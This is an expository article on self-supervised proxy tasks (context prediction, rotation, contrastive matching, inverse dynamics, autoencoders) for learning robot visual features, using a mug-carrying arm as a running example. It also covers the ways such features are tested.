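# Self-supervised proxy tasks for robot feature learning, and how the choice of task shapes the features

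## What a proxy task is and how a robot's features are tested

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data. The designer picks a task whose answers the data already contain, such as filling in a missing part of a photograph or working out which command a robot's motors received between two camera images. Researchers call this a proxy task because the designer wants the numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer, rather than the answer itself. These numbers are the network's features, and a robot can later learn a job from them instead of from raw pixels.

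In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 100 papers on robot learning and found many kinds of proxy tasks, such as rebuilding the camera image, predicting how the scene will change, inferring the robot's actions, and telling matching images from non-matching ones. Designers choose among them largely by intuition about what each will make a network learn. Experiments are needed to check whether that intuition is right, and the answer depends on what the robot is for.

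### A mug, a laptop and a table

A robot arm carries a mug of coffee over a table with a laptop on it. Its user cares about how far the mug tilts, how close it comes to the laptop and how high it travels above the table. In *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), on which this example is based, the user's wishes change from day to day. A favourite mug should stay low so that it won't break if it slips. When steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's sensors, the arm should keep well clear of the table. A full cup should avoid the laptop, while an espresso may pass close to it and leave the rest of the table free. All these wishes concern the same few quantities.

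The *state* is the set of facts about the arm and its surroundings that determine what happens next, such as joint angles, the positions of the mug and laptop, and the amount of coffee. The robot receives only an *observation*, which is whatever its sensors deliver at one moment, here a camera image. An *encoder* is a network that turns the observation into a short list of numbers called *features*, or the representation. There are perhaps 64 of them, in place of the 150,000 or so numbers in a small colour image. A *policy* maps features to actions, which are motor commands. A *reward function* maps features to a score for how good the situation is, for a task or for this user. If the features contain no information about the laptop, neither the policy nor the reward function can depend on it.

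Having people label every image with the tilt, the laptop distance and the height, and training the encoder on those labels, would take a great deal of labelling. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 in an hour, and three labels for each makes 108,000. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) adds that people are notoriously imprecise when they have to give such values as numbers. The designer would also have to know in advance which quantities every future user will care about. In a simulator, the program can supply the labels because it already holds the full state, but *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026) calls obtaining them for real scenes a major challenge.

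### From a proxy task to an encoder

Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, fit most of these methods into one scheme. A dataset supplies pairs (x, y). The encoder computes features z from x, the context, and training makes z informative about y, the target. The designer specifies the task by choosing the input, the target, the loss (the formula that scores errors) and the data. For their own experiments Chen and colleagues built five tasks this way:

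| Proxy task | Input | Target | Type of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | present image | the same image | reconstruction |
| SimCLR | present image, randomly altered | the same image, altered differently | contrastive |
| Temporal CPC | present image | next image | contrastive |
| Forward dynamics | present image and action | next image | reconstruction |
| Inverse dynamics | present and next image | the action in between | reconstruction |

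A reconstruction loss compares a prediction of the target with the target. A contrastive loss falls when the features of a matching pair are close together and those of other pairs are far apart. In bootstrapping, the network learns to predict the features that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes for the target. Consistency losses penalise different outputs for altered versions of the same image.

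In one training step on the inverse dynamics task, the recording supplies two successive images of the arm, o₁ and o₂, and the command a that the motors received in between. The encoder e turns each image into features, z₁ = e(o₁) and z₂ = e(o₂). A small second network, the prediction head d, takes both and outputs an estimate of the command, â = d(z₁, z₂). If the command turned the elbow by 2 degrees and the head outputs 5, the squared-error loss L is (5 − 2)² = 9. The training program then calculates whether a small increase in each weight of both networks would raise or lower this loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats the step with another pair of images.

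For the encoder's weights θ, the chain rule of calculus splits that calculation into three factors:

dL/dθ = dL/dâ · dâ/dz · dz/dθ

The middle factor measures how much the head's estimate depends on the features. If a number in z doesn't affect the estimate, the factor is zero for that number, and the loss doesn't directly train it. The number may still change because the features share weights inside the encoder.

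When training ends, the designer throws the head away. Chen and colleagues call this part the decoder, meaning whatever layers the proxy task needs and the later job does not. The designer keeps the encoder and builds the arm's policy or the user's reward function on top of it. This later use is called the *downstream task*.

### What the loss leaves open

The loss goes down when the features keep information that helps predict the target, and keeping any other information doesn't affect it. Experiments on proxy tasks test this principle, and the mug example shows why it matters.

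At two moments in the recording, the arm makes the same movement, but the laptop is 40 centimetres from the mug's path in one and 5 centimetres from it in the other. The command is the same in both and can be inferred from the arm's position in the images, so an encoder that gives both moments identical features can reach the same loss as one that separates them. Giving two different states the same features is called *aliasing*. Any function of the features z, including every reward function R(z), then has the same value for both states. The robot will therefore score the risky movement and the safe one alike, however many pairs of movements the user judges.

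Some aliasing happens before the encoder. A camera at the side of the table records the same image for a full mug and an empty one, so no encoder can tell them apart from that image. Aliasing can also be useful. If the encoder ignores the colour of the tablecloth, the policy doesn't have to learn that the colour is irrelevant, and it can't rely on coincidental correlations with that colour in the training data. Features only need to keep every distinction that the best policy depends on, and theorists call features that do this sufficient. But the only information the proxy loss contains about which distinctions those are is what the designer built into it.

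Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested the principle under controlled conditions. They generated pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained networks to name one of the three. Then they checked how well a simple classifier could read each attribute from the network's internal numbers. Training made the target attribute easier to read than in an untrained network of the same design, unless it was already at the ceiling. The other two became harder to read, but the classifier still did better than chance on them. The untrained networks already carried a good deal of information, and in one design colour was perfectly readable. Information that the task does not need can therefore remain in the features after training, so finding the laptop's position there would not show that the proxy task put it there.

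In the same experiments, when shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the networks came to represent colour almost perfectly and shape much less well, in some layers less well than before training. Features can therefore lose information that helps with the prediction if easier information predicts the target equally well. On the table, the mug normally tilts with the gripper, so features that record the gripper's angle already give the head whatever the mug's tilt would add. The mug's tilt adds information only when the mug slips. Hermann and Lampinen made their own labels, whereas a proxy task takes its targets from the recording, but the weights change by the same procedure in both cases.

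The training data shape the features as much as the loss does. Chen and colleagues trained encoders with SimCLR, in which the encoder learns to match two altered copies of one image among many other images, and then mapped which pixels influenced the output. In CoinRun, a video game with obstacles and gold, these pixels lay mostly in the background, whose outline shifts quickly as the player moves and so distinguishes one frame from the next. In a simulation of a finger spinning an object, the background hardly changes, and the influential pixels lay on the moving parts. They believe that features of the background displaced features of the obstacles in CoinRun. Maps of this kind are suggestive at best, but the explanation is consistent with the loss, which rewards features that distinguish images.

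### Three ways to test features

*Downstream success* is the most direct test. The experimenter trains a policy on the features, runs the robot and counts how often it completes the task. This takes many runs. *HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which compares 20 encoders on simulated two-armed robots, ran each policy 150 times on each of 12 tasks, or 1,800 runs for one encoder on one set of tasks. The test also needs a fair baseline. On a task in which an agent must move to a marked region, all five of Chen and colleagues' proxy tasks scored 0.81 to 0.83. Behaviour cloning (copying demonstrated actions) without any proxy task scored 0.74 on randomly altered images and 0.81 on unaltered ones, so the proxy tasks showed a clear gain only over the weaker baseline. Over all ten tasks, no proxy task brought consistent large improvements.

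A *probe* is a small model that an experimenter trains on fixed features to predict one known fact. For the mug, it could be a linear regression from the 64 numbers to the laptop distance, tested on images held back from training. Probes have been used longest in language processing, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews their weaknesses there. A probe can recover a fair amount even from random features, so its score means little unless it is compared with the score of a probe trained on an untrained encoder's features. A powerful probe may also memorise its training examples. One check is to retrain it on shuffled labels. If it does nearly as well, the original score reflects the probe more than the features. Linear probes tend to pass this check, while more complex ones tend to fail it.

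*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a probe's success is good evidence that the information is present, but its failure is poor evidence that the information is absent, since another probe might have found it. A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a network's internal numbers can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

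*Preference accuracy* asks whether the features support a model of what a person wants. In the SIRL experiments Bobu and colleagues presented pairs of arm movements, A and B, to a simulated person whose reward was a weighted sum of quantities such as tilt and laptop distance. They trained a reward model R on top of the features so that it matched the person's choices, using the formula

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

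The score is the percentage of unseen pairs for which the model picks the same movement as the person, averaged over 20 randomly drawn sets of weights. Random guessing scores about 50%. The same experiments included a linear probe for the underlying quantities. The simulated arm had no camera. Its encoder received 97 exact numbers for each of 21 moments, so the scores don't show how well the quantities could be read from images.

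The three tests can disagree because they measure different things. An arm that carries every mug over the laptop can have a perfect success rate even though it has learned nothing about its user. A probe's error is averaged over many images, whereas a run can fail at the single moment when the fingers close. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports a disagreement between probe scores and success rates for two versions of ResNet-34, a standard image network. A probe explained 73% of the variation in the robot's actions using the version pretrained on labelled photographs, and 54% using the version with random starting weights. Yet the pretrained version succeeded in only 74.5% of runs, compared with 82.1% for the other. The probe scores did identify the best network in the comparison, a different pretrained one that succeeded in 97.0% of runs.

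### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

These results also depend on whether the encoder is frozen or fine-tuned after the proxy task. A *frozen* encoder keeps its weights while the policy or reward model learns, so whatever it aliases stays aliased. A *fine-tuned* encoder keeps learning with the downstream model. The image still shows the laptop, so if ignoring it causes errors on the new training data, the encoder can begin to separate the two moments it had merged.

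Liang and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders on RoboTwin, one of their two sets of tasks, and success rates rose by 2 to 26 percentage points. Probes for the commanded motion and the robot's configuration improved for all five encoders, but the probe for object positions got worse for four. Policy training had moved the features towards what the demonstrated actions required, which for the mug task may not include the laptop's position.

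Testing an encoder with its features frozen shows more clearly what the proxy task contributed, although engineers often fine-tune the encoder in practice. Published comparisons do not always separate the two. In the SIRL experiments, every method except SIRL predicted preferences better with unfrozen features, so the autoencoder's preference accuracy, for example, may reflect both what it learned from reconstructing the input and what it learned afterwards from the person's choices.

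## Guessing where an image patch belongs

*Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (Doersch, Gupta and Efros, 2015) uses the arrangement of parts within a photograph as a proxy task. The network received a patch of 96 by 96 pixels and a second patch from one of the eight positions around it, with no information about where in the photograph they lay. It gave a probability for each of the eight positions the second patch could have come from. Random guessing is right 12.5% of the time.

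The same encoder processed each patch separately, and only the last few layers received the features of both. Most of the interpretation therefore had to happen in the encoder, which is the part the designer keeps. Doersch and colleagues trained it for about four weeks on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, without using the dataset's labels.

Guessing where one patch lies relative to another was meant to make the network recognise objects. A person has to know what a cat looks like to tell that a patch showing the tip of its ear belongs above a patch showing its eye. The idea came from language processing, where models had learned useful features for words by predicting the words around them.

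### How well the features transferred

The main test was object detection on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of everyday photographs in which a program must find and name objects of 20 kinds. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100. A network with random starting weights reached 39.8 after training on the detection data. Training first on the patch task raised the score to 46.3, and training first on ImageNet's labels raised it to 54.2. Doersch and colleagues knew of no result better than 46.3 that used only the labels in the detection data.

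The proxy task did as well as ImageNet labels on a second test, in which the network had to estimate which way each surface in a room faces. Its average error was 33.2 degrees, against 33.3 with the labels and 38.6 from random weights. Doersch and colleagues suggest that learning to name objects does little to make a network represent geometry. A car wheel has the same label from any angle, but its angle affects which part of the car appears in the next patch. For the robot with the mug, the proxy task would favour features that record tilt, since tipping the mug changes where the handle sits relative to the rim. It would do less to favour features that record the distance to a laptop across the table, because each training example covers only two neighbouring patches.

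The network's accuracy on the patch task is weaker evidence that it learned to recognize objects, as its designers hoped. It placed 38.4% of patches correctly, about as well as people do. Doersch and colleagues expected the task to be easier with patches taken only from inside objects, but accuracy was 39.2%. Only cars stood out, at 45.6%. The features did help with finding objects, but the network evidently also used the layout of the rest of the image.

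### The colour fringes

Doersch and colleagues anticipated some ways of solving the task without recognising anything. A line or texture that continues from one patch into the next reveals how they are arranged, so they left a gap of 48 pixels between patches and shifted each one randomly by up to 7 pixels. They did not anticipate that the camera lens could also reveal a patch's position.

A lens bends light of different colours by slightly different amounts. In some cameras this shrinks the green channel towards the centre of the image relative to the red and blue channels, which leaves thin green and magenta fringes along edges. The direction and width of the fringes depend on where the edge lies in the image, so a network that detects them can use them to locate each patch. If one patch lay 200 pixels left of the centre and the other 56 pixels left at the same height, the second must be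 the right-hand neighbour, whatever the patches show.

The researchers noticed the problem when they searched for patches with similar features and found that some matched patches from the same place in other photographs, regardless of content. To check their explanation, they trained a network to predict a patch's absolute position. It did poorly on most photographs, but on the 10% where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre.

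They tried two remedies. One removes the green-magenta component from every pixel. With a = (−1, 2, −1) as the direction from magenta to green, a pixel p = (red, green, blue) becomes

p′ = p − ((p · a) / 6) a

A slightly green pixel (100, 130, 100) has p · a = 60, so the program subtracts 10 times a and gets (110, 110, 110), which is grey. The other remedy replaces two of the three colour channels, chosen at random, with noise. The detection scores were similar, at 45.7 for the first remedy and 46.3 for the second. The first remedy raised the position error on the easiest photographs from 0.255 to 0.321. This is still better than guessing the centre, so some information about position remained.

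A network can get the answer right by recognising cats or by using the colour fringes left by the lens, and the proxy loss can be low either way. The researchers found this shortcut by checking which patches had similar features, because the loss alone would have suggested that training had succeeded.

### Guessing which way up an image is

*Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis, 2018) proposed a simpler task. The method makes four copies of a photograph, rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the network predicts the rotation of each. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct rotation, averaged over the four copies.

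Gidaris and colleagues' reasoning for their rotation task resembled that of Doersch and colleagues. To detect that a photograph of a dog is upside down, a network should have to find the dog, recognise it and learn how dogs usually stand. The task depends on people's habit of photographing things upright, and it fails for pictures that show only round objects. A program can make quarter turns by rearranging pixels, which avoids the faint traces that resizing leaves and that a network could detect. When Gidaris and colleagues added turns of 45 degrees, which require the program to compute new pixel values, accuracy on a later object-naming test fell slightly, from 89.06% to 88.51%.

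On PASCAL detection, the rotation features scored 54.4, compared with 51.1 for the patch task and 56.8 for ImageNet labels, all with improved training methods. The most useful rotation features came from before the end of the network. In a network of four blocks, a classifier named objects correctly 89.06% of the time from the second block's output, but only 61.73% from the fourth's. Gidaris and colleagues assume that the later blocks had specialised in telling rotations apart.

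This task is much easier with a robot's recordings than with holiday photographs. If the camera is fixed, the edge of the table appears at the same place in every image, so a network can infer the rotation from that edge alone. It could then give an upright mug and a tilted one the same features without increasing the loss.

### Matching altered copies

Rotation prediction trains a network to detect an alteration. Contrastive learning on altered copies does the opposite and trains the network to give an image the same features despite the alteration. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced a widely used version, SimCLR, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. The program gives each of an image's two copies its own random crop, colour change and blur. For copy i with partner j, the loss is

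ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

where s is the similarity of two copies' features, from −1 to 1, the sum runs over the copies of all images in the training step except i itself, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity count.

Two images give four copies, so each copy has one partner to distinguish from two others. If its similarity is 0.8 to the partner and 0.2 to each of the others, and τ is 0.5, the fraction is 4.95 / (4.95 + 1.49 + 1.49), or 62%, and the loss is 0.47. Raising the similarity to the partner to 1 lowers the loss to 0.34.

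This task has a colour shortcut too. Two crops of one photograph usually contain a similar mix of colours, and Chen, Kornblith and colleagues showed that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell photographs apart. They believe that networks use this shortcut, which would explain why random colour changes help so much. When the network was trained with weak colour changes, a linear classifier on its frozen features labelled 59.6% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 63.2% for strong changes. No single type of alteration was enough to produce good features, even though the network could match two views of the same photograph almost perfectly.

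*An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives a mathematical explanation of why combining cropping with colour changes works. In a simplified model where the crop contains only one kind of object, adding brightness changes to cropping halves the smallest distance between different images of the same kind. Without cropping, the colour changes have much less effect.

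SimCLR also did much better than the earlier tasks. It reached 69.3% accuracy on ImageNet with a network of 24 million weights, while rotation prediction had reached 55.4% with 86 million. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues criticised the older tasks as somewhat ad hoc. Researchers have since largely stopped using patch positions and rotations as the main way to train general image encoders, but they still train networks to match altered copies. DINOv2, an encoder that robot researchers often take ready-made, learns partly by matching different crops of one image. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) recommends contrastive learning as a practical way to keep a network from merging inputs with different meanings, such as a handwritten 3 and 5. It adds that the method gives no formal guarantee and that the alterations must preserve the meaning.

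### Alterations as statements about what matters

Whether an alteration preserves an image's meaning depends on the job, so a designer who chooses the alterations is also assuming which information the job doesn't need. A robot that sorts red blocks from green ones needs colour, but a colour change can make a red block look green. Training with such changes pushes the encoder to represent both blocks the same way. Cropping and resizing change an object's apparent size and position, which an arm needs to reach for it.

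In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) measured how much colour information features lose when encoders are trained on colour-altered images. They trained encoders on 32-by-32-pixel images with a method that matches altered copies of the same image but doesn't push different images apart. They then froze the encoders and trained linear classifiers to name everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-100), where colour matters little, and 102 kinds of flower. They tried both the usual strong colour changes and milder ones that imitate changes in natural light.

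| Colour changes in training | Everyday objects and animals | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.93% | 36.47% |
| Usual, including random conversion to grey | 59.93% | 30.00% |
| Imitating natural light | 47.31% | 42.75% |
| Features of the last two encoders joined | 63.54% | 51.66% |

The usual colour changes gave the best single encoder for objects and the worst for flowers. SimCLR showed the same pattern, scoring 35.29% on flowers with the usual changes and 45.00% with the milder ones. After training on ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, however, the usual changes did slightly better on flowers, 93.16% against 90.29%. Zini and colleagues suggest that shape and texture are clear enough at that size to identify a flower without much help from colour. A robot sorting blocks that differ only in colour could not use shape or texture instead.

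Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, tested rotation in the same way. They added random quarter turns to the alterations in MoCo, another contrastive method, and trained a linear classifier to read an image's rotation from the frozen features. Adding the turns lowered the classifier's accuracy from 61.1% to 43.3%, where guessing gives 25%, and lowered accuracy at naming objects from 81.0% to 79.4%.

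To fix this, they gave the encoder several heads. One head learned to ignore every alteration, and each of the others learned to ignore all but one. The shared encoder had to keep the information any head needed, and the rotation score rose to 65.2%, with object accuracy at 80.2%. A designer using this method still has to list the alterations, but no longer has to know in advance which ones the later job can ignore.

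The encoder also keeps more information than the loss formula suggests. SimCLR applies its loss to the output of a small head, which the designer later discards. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues added rotation to the alterations and trained small networks to predict it from the features before and after the head. The networks were right 67.6% of the time using the encoder's features, but only 25.6% of the time using the head's output, which is no better than guessing. A robot that uses the encoder may therefore still have access to some of the information that the task was meant to remove.

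### Rotation against actions on simulated robots

None of these tests involved a robot. In *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation During Deployment*, Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) compared rotation prediction with guessing the action (inverse dynamics). They trained policies by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards from trial and error, while training the same encoder on a proxy task. Then they moved each policy to an altered environment without rewards. Because the proxy tasks don't need rewards, the encoder could keep learning from them, with one weight update at every step the robot took.

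The first comparison covered nine simulated movement tasks, such as walking, balancing a pole on a cart and catching a ball in a cup, with colours changed at random after training. Inverse dynamics with continued learning scored higher than rotation prediction on all nine, for example 563 against 314 for catching the ball and 468 against 330 for walking. Rotation prediction scored lower than using no proxy task on eight of the nine. A contrastive task with continued learning beat both on walking, running and reaching. Hansen and colleagues argue that inverse dynamics suits motor control because it links images to actions, while rotation prediction uses only images.

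In the second comparison, an agent moved through a maze and collected objects, and the researchers changed the textures or the lighting after training. Higher scores are better:

| Change to the maze | No proxy task | Inverse dynamics, encoder fixed | Inverse dynamics, still learning | Rotation, encoder fixed | Rotation, still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | −380 | −302 | −428 | −206 | −74 |
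| Floor | −320 | −47 | −530 | −294 | −209 |
| Ceiling | −171 | 166 | −508 | 128 | 281 |
| Lights | −30 | 239 | −460 | −84 | 312 |

Hansen and colleagues conclude that rotation prediction is better for tasks that require understanding the scene. The table supports this only for encoders that keep learning. When the encoder was fixed after training, inverse dynamics had the higher average in three of the four mazes, although the uncertainty on those averages is large. Continued learning made inverse dynamics worse in every maze and rotation prediction better. One possible reason is that the maze agent chooses from a small set of separate actions, which makes the action easier to guess. The maze policies also used a different reinforcement learning method from the movement policies, so the type of task may not be the only cause of the reversal.

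The researchers also tested a real arm on pushing a cube to a target. On a patterned tablecloth not used in training, the arm succeeded in 88% of 25 runs with inverse dynamics and continued learning, and in 60% with no proxy task. They did not try rotation prediction on the arm, so they compared it with inverse dynamics only in simulation.

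## Rebuilding the camera image

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns the image into features, its decoder turns those features back into an image, and the loss measures how much the two images differ. The features contain far fewer numbers than the image, so the encoder has to compress it. Unlike in contrastive learning, the designer doesn't have to decide which changes to the image the features should ignore.

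In *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*, Finn, Tan and colleagues (2015) used an autoencoder to teach a PR2 research robot to handle objects with one arm. They forced the autoencoder's features to be positions in the image, because controlling the arm depended more on where things were than on what they were.

### From an image to 16 points

The encoder takes a colour image of 240 by 240 pixels and passes it through three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across it. The last layer produces 16 maps, each with high values wherever one learned pattern appears. A step called a spatial softmax turns the values a in map c into probabilities:

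s_c(i, j) = exp(a_c(i, j)/α) / Σ exp(a_c(i′, j′)/α)

The sum runs over all positions in the map, and α is a learned constant that sets how strongly the probability concentrates on the highest value. The encoder then computes the average position under these probabilities:

f_c = (Σ i · s_c(i, j), Σ j · s_c(i, j))

If a map has 90% of its probability at column 50 and 10% at column 60, the horizontal coordinate is 51. The 16 maps give 16 points, or 32 numbers, which are the decoder's only input. The decoder is a single linear layer that rebuilds a small grey version of the image.

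The same softmax step appears in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015), where the network learned to output motor torques directly. Reconstruction needs only images, but Finn and colleagues point out that training a network to output torques requires examples of the right torques, so somebody must already have solved the task.

There were two reasons for using positions as features. First, the robot's learning method uses only five runs at a time to fit linear equations that predict how the motors change the state. Coordinates that move with an object suit such equations better than numbers that switch on when an object appears. Second, the design has few weights to train, so about 5,000 images per task were enough, although the first layer started from filters that another network had learned from ImageNet's labels.

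The loss has a second term besides the pixel error:

L = Σₜ ‖Iₜ − Îₜ‖² + ‖(fₜ₊₁ − fₜ) − (fₜ − fₜ₋₁)‖²

Iₜ is the small grey image at moment t and Îₜ is the decoder's reconstruction of it. The second term penalises sudden changes in a point's velocity. A point that moves 3 pixels and then another 3 adds nothing to the penalty, while one that moves 3 and then 7 adds 16.

### What the robot learned to do

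The robot first attempted each task without vision, using only its joint angles and the position of its gripper. It recorded camera images during about 50 attempts of five seconds each, and the researchers used these images to train the autoencoder. They then showed the robot the finished task. The encoder turned this view into target points, and the robot learned movements that brought the current points to the targets. Each controller needed 10 to 15 minutes of practice in total.

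| Task | With the learned points | Without vision |
|---|---|---|
| Push a Lego block 30 cm | 0.9 cm from the target | 4.6 cm from the target |
| Drop a bag from a spoon into a bowl | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Scoop a bag of rice into a bowl | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hang a loop of rope on a hook | 60 of 70 | 7 of 70 |

The rope test included three hook positions that the robot had not practised, and it succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts there.

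Finn and colleagues also tried a more conventional autoencoder that compressed the image to 32 unrestricted numbers. It rebuilt images better than the spatial autoencoder, with a loss of 5.29 compared with 6.01, but this did not make its features more useful to the robot. The controllers built on them became unstable and left the Lego block an average of 24.3 cm from the target.

Even the spatial autoencoder used some of its points for changes in lighting and camera exposure, because these affect many pixels. The researchers removed such points with a separate rule, keeping a point only if at least 95% of its map's probability lay at the peak throughout a two-second recording of the goal. For the rice task, three of the 16 points passed. When they skipped this step on the Lego task, the controller became unstable, although the encoder and its loss were the same.

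The remaining points tracked objects that had moved during the recordings, not the background. One likely reason is that the camera never moved, so the decoder could draw the same background every time without information from the features. In the example of the arm with the mug, if the laptop stayed in one place throughout the recordings, the features wouldn't need to record its position and might not track it when someone moved it later. The design also outputs exactly one point per map, so it can't represent a hidden object or two identical cups well.

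### Why small objects can disappear

Autoencoders commonly use the mean squared error over all N pixels:

MSE = (1/N) Σ (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²

where xₙ is the true brightness of pixel n, from 0 to 1, and x̂ₙ is the decoder's value. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, an object of 4 by 4 pixels covers 16 of 4,096. If the decoder leaves it out and is wrong by 0.5 at each of those pixels, the MSE rises by 16 × 0.25 / 4,096, or about 0.001. If the decoder draws the object perfectly but makes the entire image too bright by 0.05, the MSE rises by 0.0025.

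Most people would hardly notice the brightness error, but it adds two and a half times as much to the reconstruction loss as leaving out the object. An encoder that can store only one of the two therefore achieves a lower loss by storing the brightness. The object would have to cover about 41 pixels before leaving it out added as much to the loss. An encoder with enough features can store both, so a small object is most likely to be left out when the encoder has few features or training stops early.

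### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) also charges for the information that the features carry. For each feature, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the training program draws the feature's value at random from a bell curve with that mean and spread. The decoder has to rebuild the image from these noisy values. The loss adds a penalty to the reconstruction error for each feature:

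½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case the feature is pure noise and carries no information about the image. When μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, it is about 2.3. Training therefore favors using a feature only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than its penalty, and how often it does depends on how the designer weights the two terms. The penalty makes the features smoother, so nearby values decode to similar images, but it may also lead the encoder to leave out details that affect few pixels.

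Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016), in *Loss is its own Reward*, tested VAEs on six Atari games. They pretrained encoders on 100,000 steps of random play, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. With VAE pretraining, the final score was 51% of the score from random starting weights in BeamRider, 62% in Breakout, 82% in Qbert and 107% in Space Invaders. It made almost no difference in Pong and Seaquest. Pretraining on inverse dynamics gave between 96% and 102% in all six games.

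Shelhamer and colleagues call the VAE mostly harmful. The small-object problem could explain the harm in Breakout, which depends on a ball only a few pixels wide, but Pong also depends on a ball that small, and the VAE did no harm there. Breakout scores were also erratic in these experiments. Just rescaling the starting weights, with no proxy task, reduced the score to 39%. In the SIRL experiments, autoencoder features also did poorly at predicting a simulated person's preferences.

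### Filling in hidden patches

A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides most of the image and rebuilds what is missing. An image of 224 by 224 pixels divides into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. If the program hides 75% of them at random, the encoder receives the other 49. A smaller decoder takes their features and placeholders for the hidden patches, and predicts the missing pixels.

Hiding so much makes the task harder to solve by copying. If only one patch of a mug were missing, the network could continue the colours around it. With most of the mug missing, the network does better if it recognises the mug and works out its size and tilt from the visible parts. If all the patches showing a small object are hidden and nothing else reveals it, the network can't recover the object, and the best prediction under a squared error is the average of what might be there.

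In *Real-World Robot Learning with Masked Visual Pre-training*, Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trained such encoders on up to 4.5 million images, mostly from videos people recorded with wearable cameras. They froze the encoder and trained policies for a real arm to imitate up to 80 demonstrations per task. When the task was to pick up eight kinds of fruit, the arm succeeded in 93.8% of runs with a masked autoencoder and 18.8% with CLIP, an encoder of similar size trained to match images with captions.

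This comparison doesn't isolate the proxy task, because CLIP was trained on different data, a collection of 400 million captioned images. The recordings of hands manipulating objects may have helped as much as the masking did. The amount of data clearly mattered. Enlarging the encoder from 22 to 86 million weights brought no improvement and even hurt performance on a smaller collection of 700,000 images, but the larger encoder did better on the full collection.

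Another experiment indicates that the frozen features recorded both colour and shape. Radosavovic and colleagues trained a robot hand to reach for a yellow cube, then tested it with other objects. It also reached for a wooden cube and a yellow ball, but stayed still for a blue object of a different shape. When the yellow cube lay beside another object, the hand reached for the cube.

### The dispute over reconstruction

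Supporters of reconstruction argue that it requires fewer guesses about what matters. In *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that people choose which images to record but don't tell the network which features to emphasise or which changes to ignore. Training an encoder to rebuild the pixels rewards it for keeping information such as colour, which the block-sorting robot needs.

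Their own encoder, Pixio, is a masked autoencoder trained on two billion images from the web. They froze it and trained a linear model on its features to estimate the distance to each point in photographs of rooms. The estimates were within 25% of the true distance for 90.8% of pixels, compared with 76.3% for DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. When a more powerful model replaced the linear one, the gap narrowed, with Pixio at 95.5% and DINOv3 at 93.2%. A robot arm has to estimate distance to keep a mug away from a laptop, so this test is more relevant to robotics than naming objects is.

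The original masked autoencoder could fill in a missing patch plausibly by copying from its neighbours, much as the network in the patch-position task could follow a line across a gap. Yang and colleagues therefore hid squares of 4 by 4 patches. They advise against 8 by 8 squares, which make the missing content unpredictable. They also found that the best features in a 32-block encoder of the original design appeared at the 20th block. They suspect that the decoder was too small and that the last part of the encoder had begun reconstructing pixels in its place, so they gave Pixio a deeper decoder.

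Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that the pixel loss itself favors the wrong features. They split small photographs into components and ranked these by how much of the variation in pixel values each one explains. A linear autoencoder that can keep only some of the components keeps the top ones, because that reduces the error most. They then trained networks to name objects using only some of each image's components. Accuracy was 45% with the top components, which explained 90% of the variation, and 55% with the bottom components, which explained only 20%.

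Autoencoders also learn the top components first and the others much more slowly. This would explain why masked autoencoders keep improving long after their pictures start to look good. In another experiment, Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders of the same design, one of which also had to name the object in the image. The two could reach the same reconstruction error while their accuracy at naming ten kinds of object ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The loss alone wasn't enough to distinguish good features from bad ones, as Finn and colleagues had found on the PR2.

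The mismatch grew with more detailed images and more kinds of objects, and was small for images without backgrounds. Masking reduced it, though the best mask size depended on the dataset. Adding random noise to every pixel, another common way to make the task harder, had no effect in the linear model.

All these accuracies are for naming objects, which the PR2 didn't have to do. Broad patches of light and dark may not help much in telling a cat from a dog, but they can show where a laptop is. The argument applies more directly to small things that a robot must find or touch, such as a handle or the rim of a cup.

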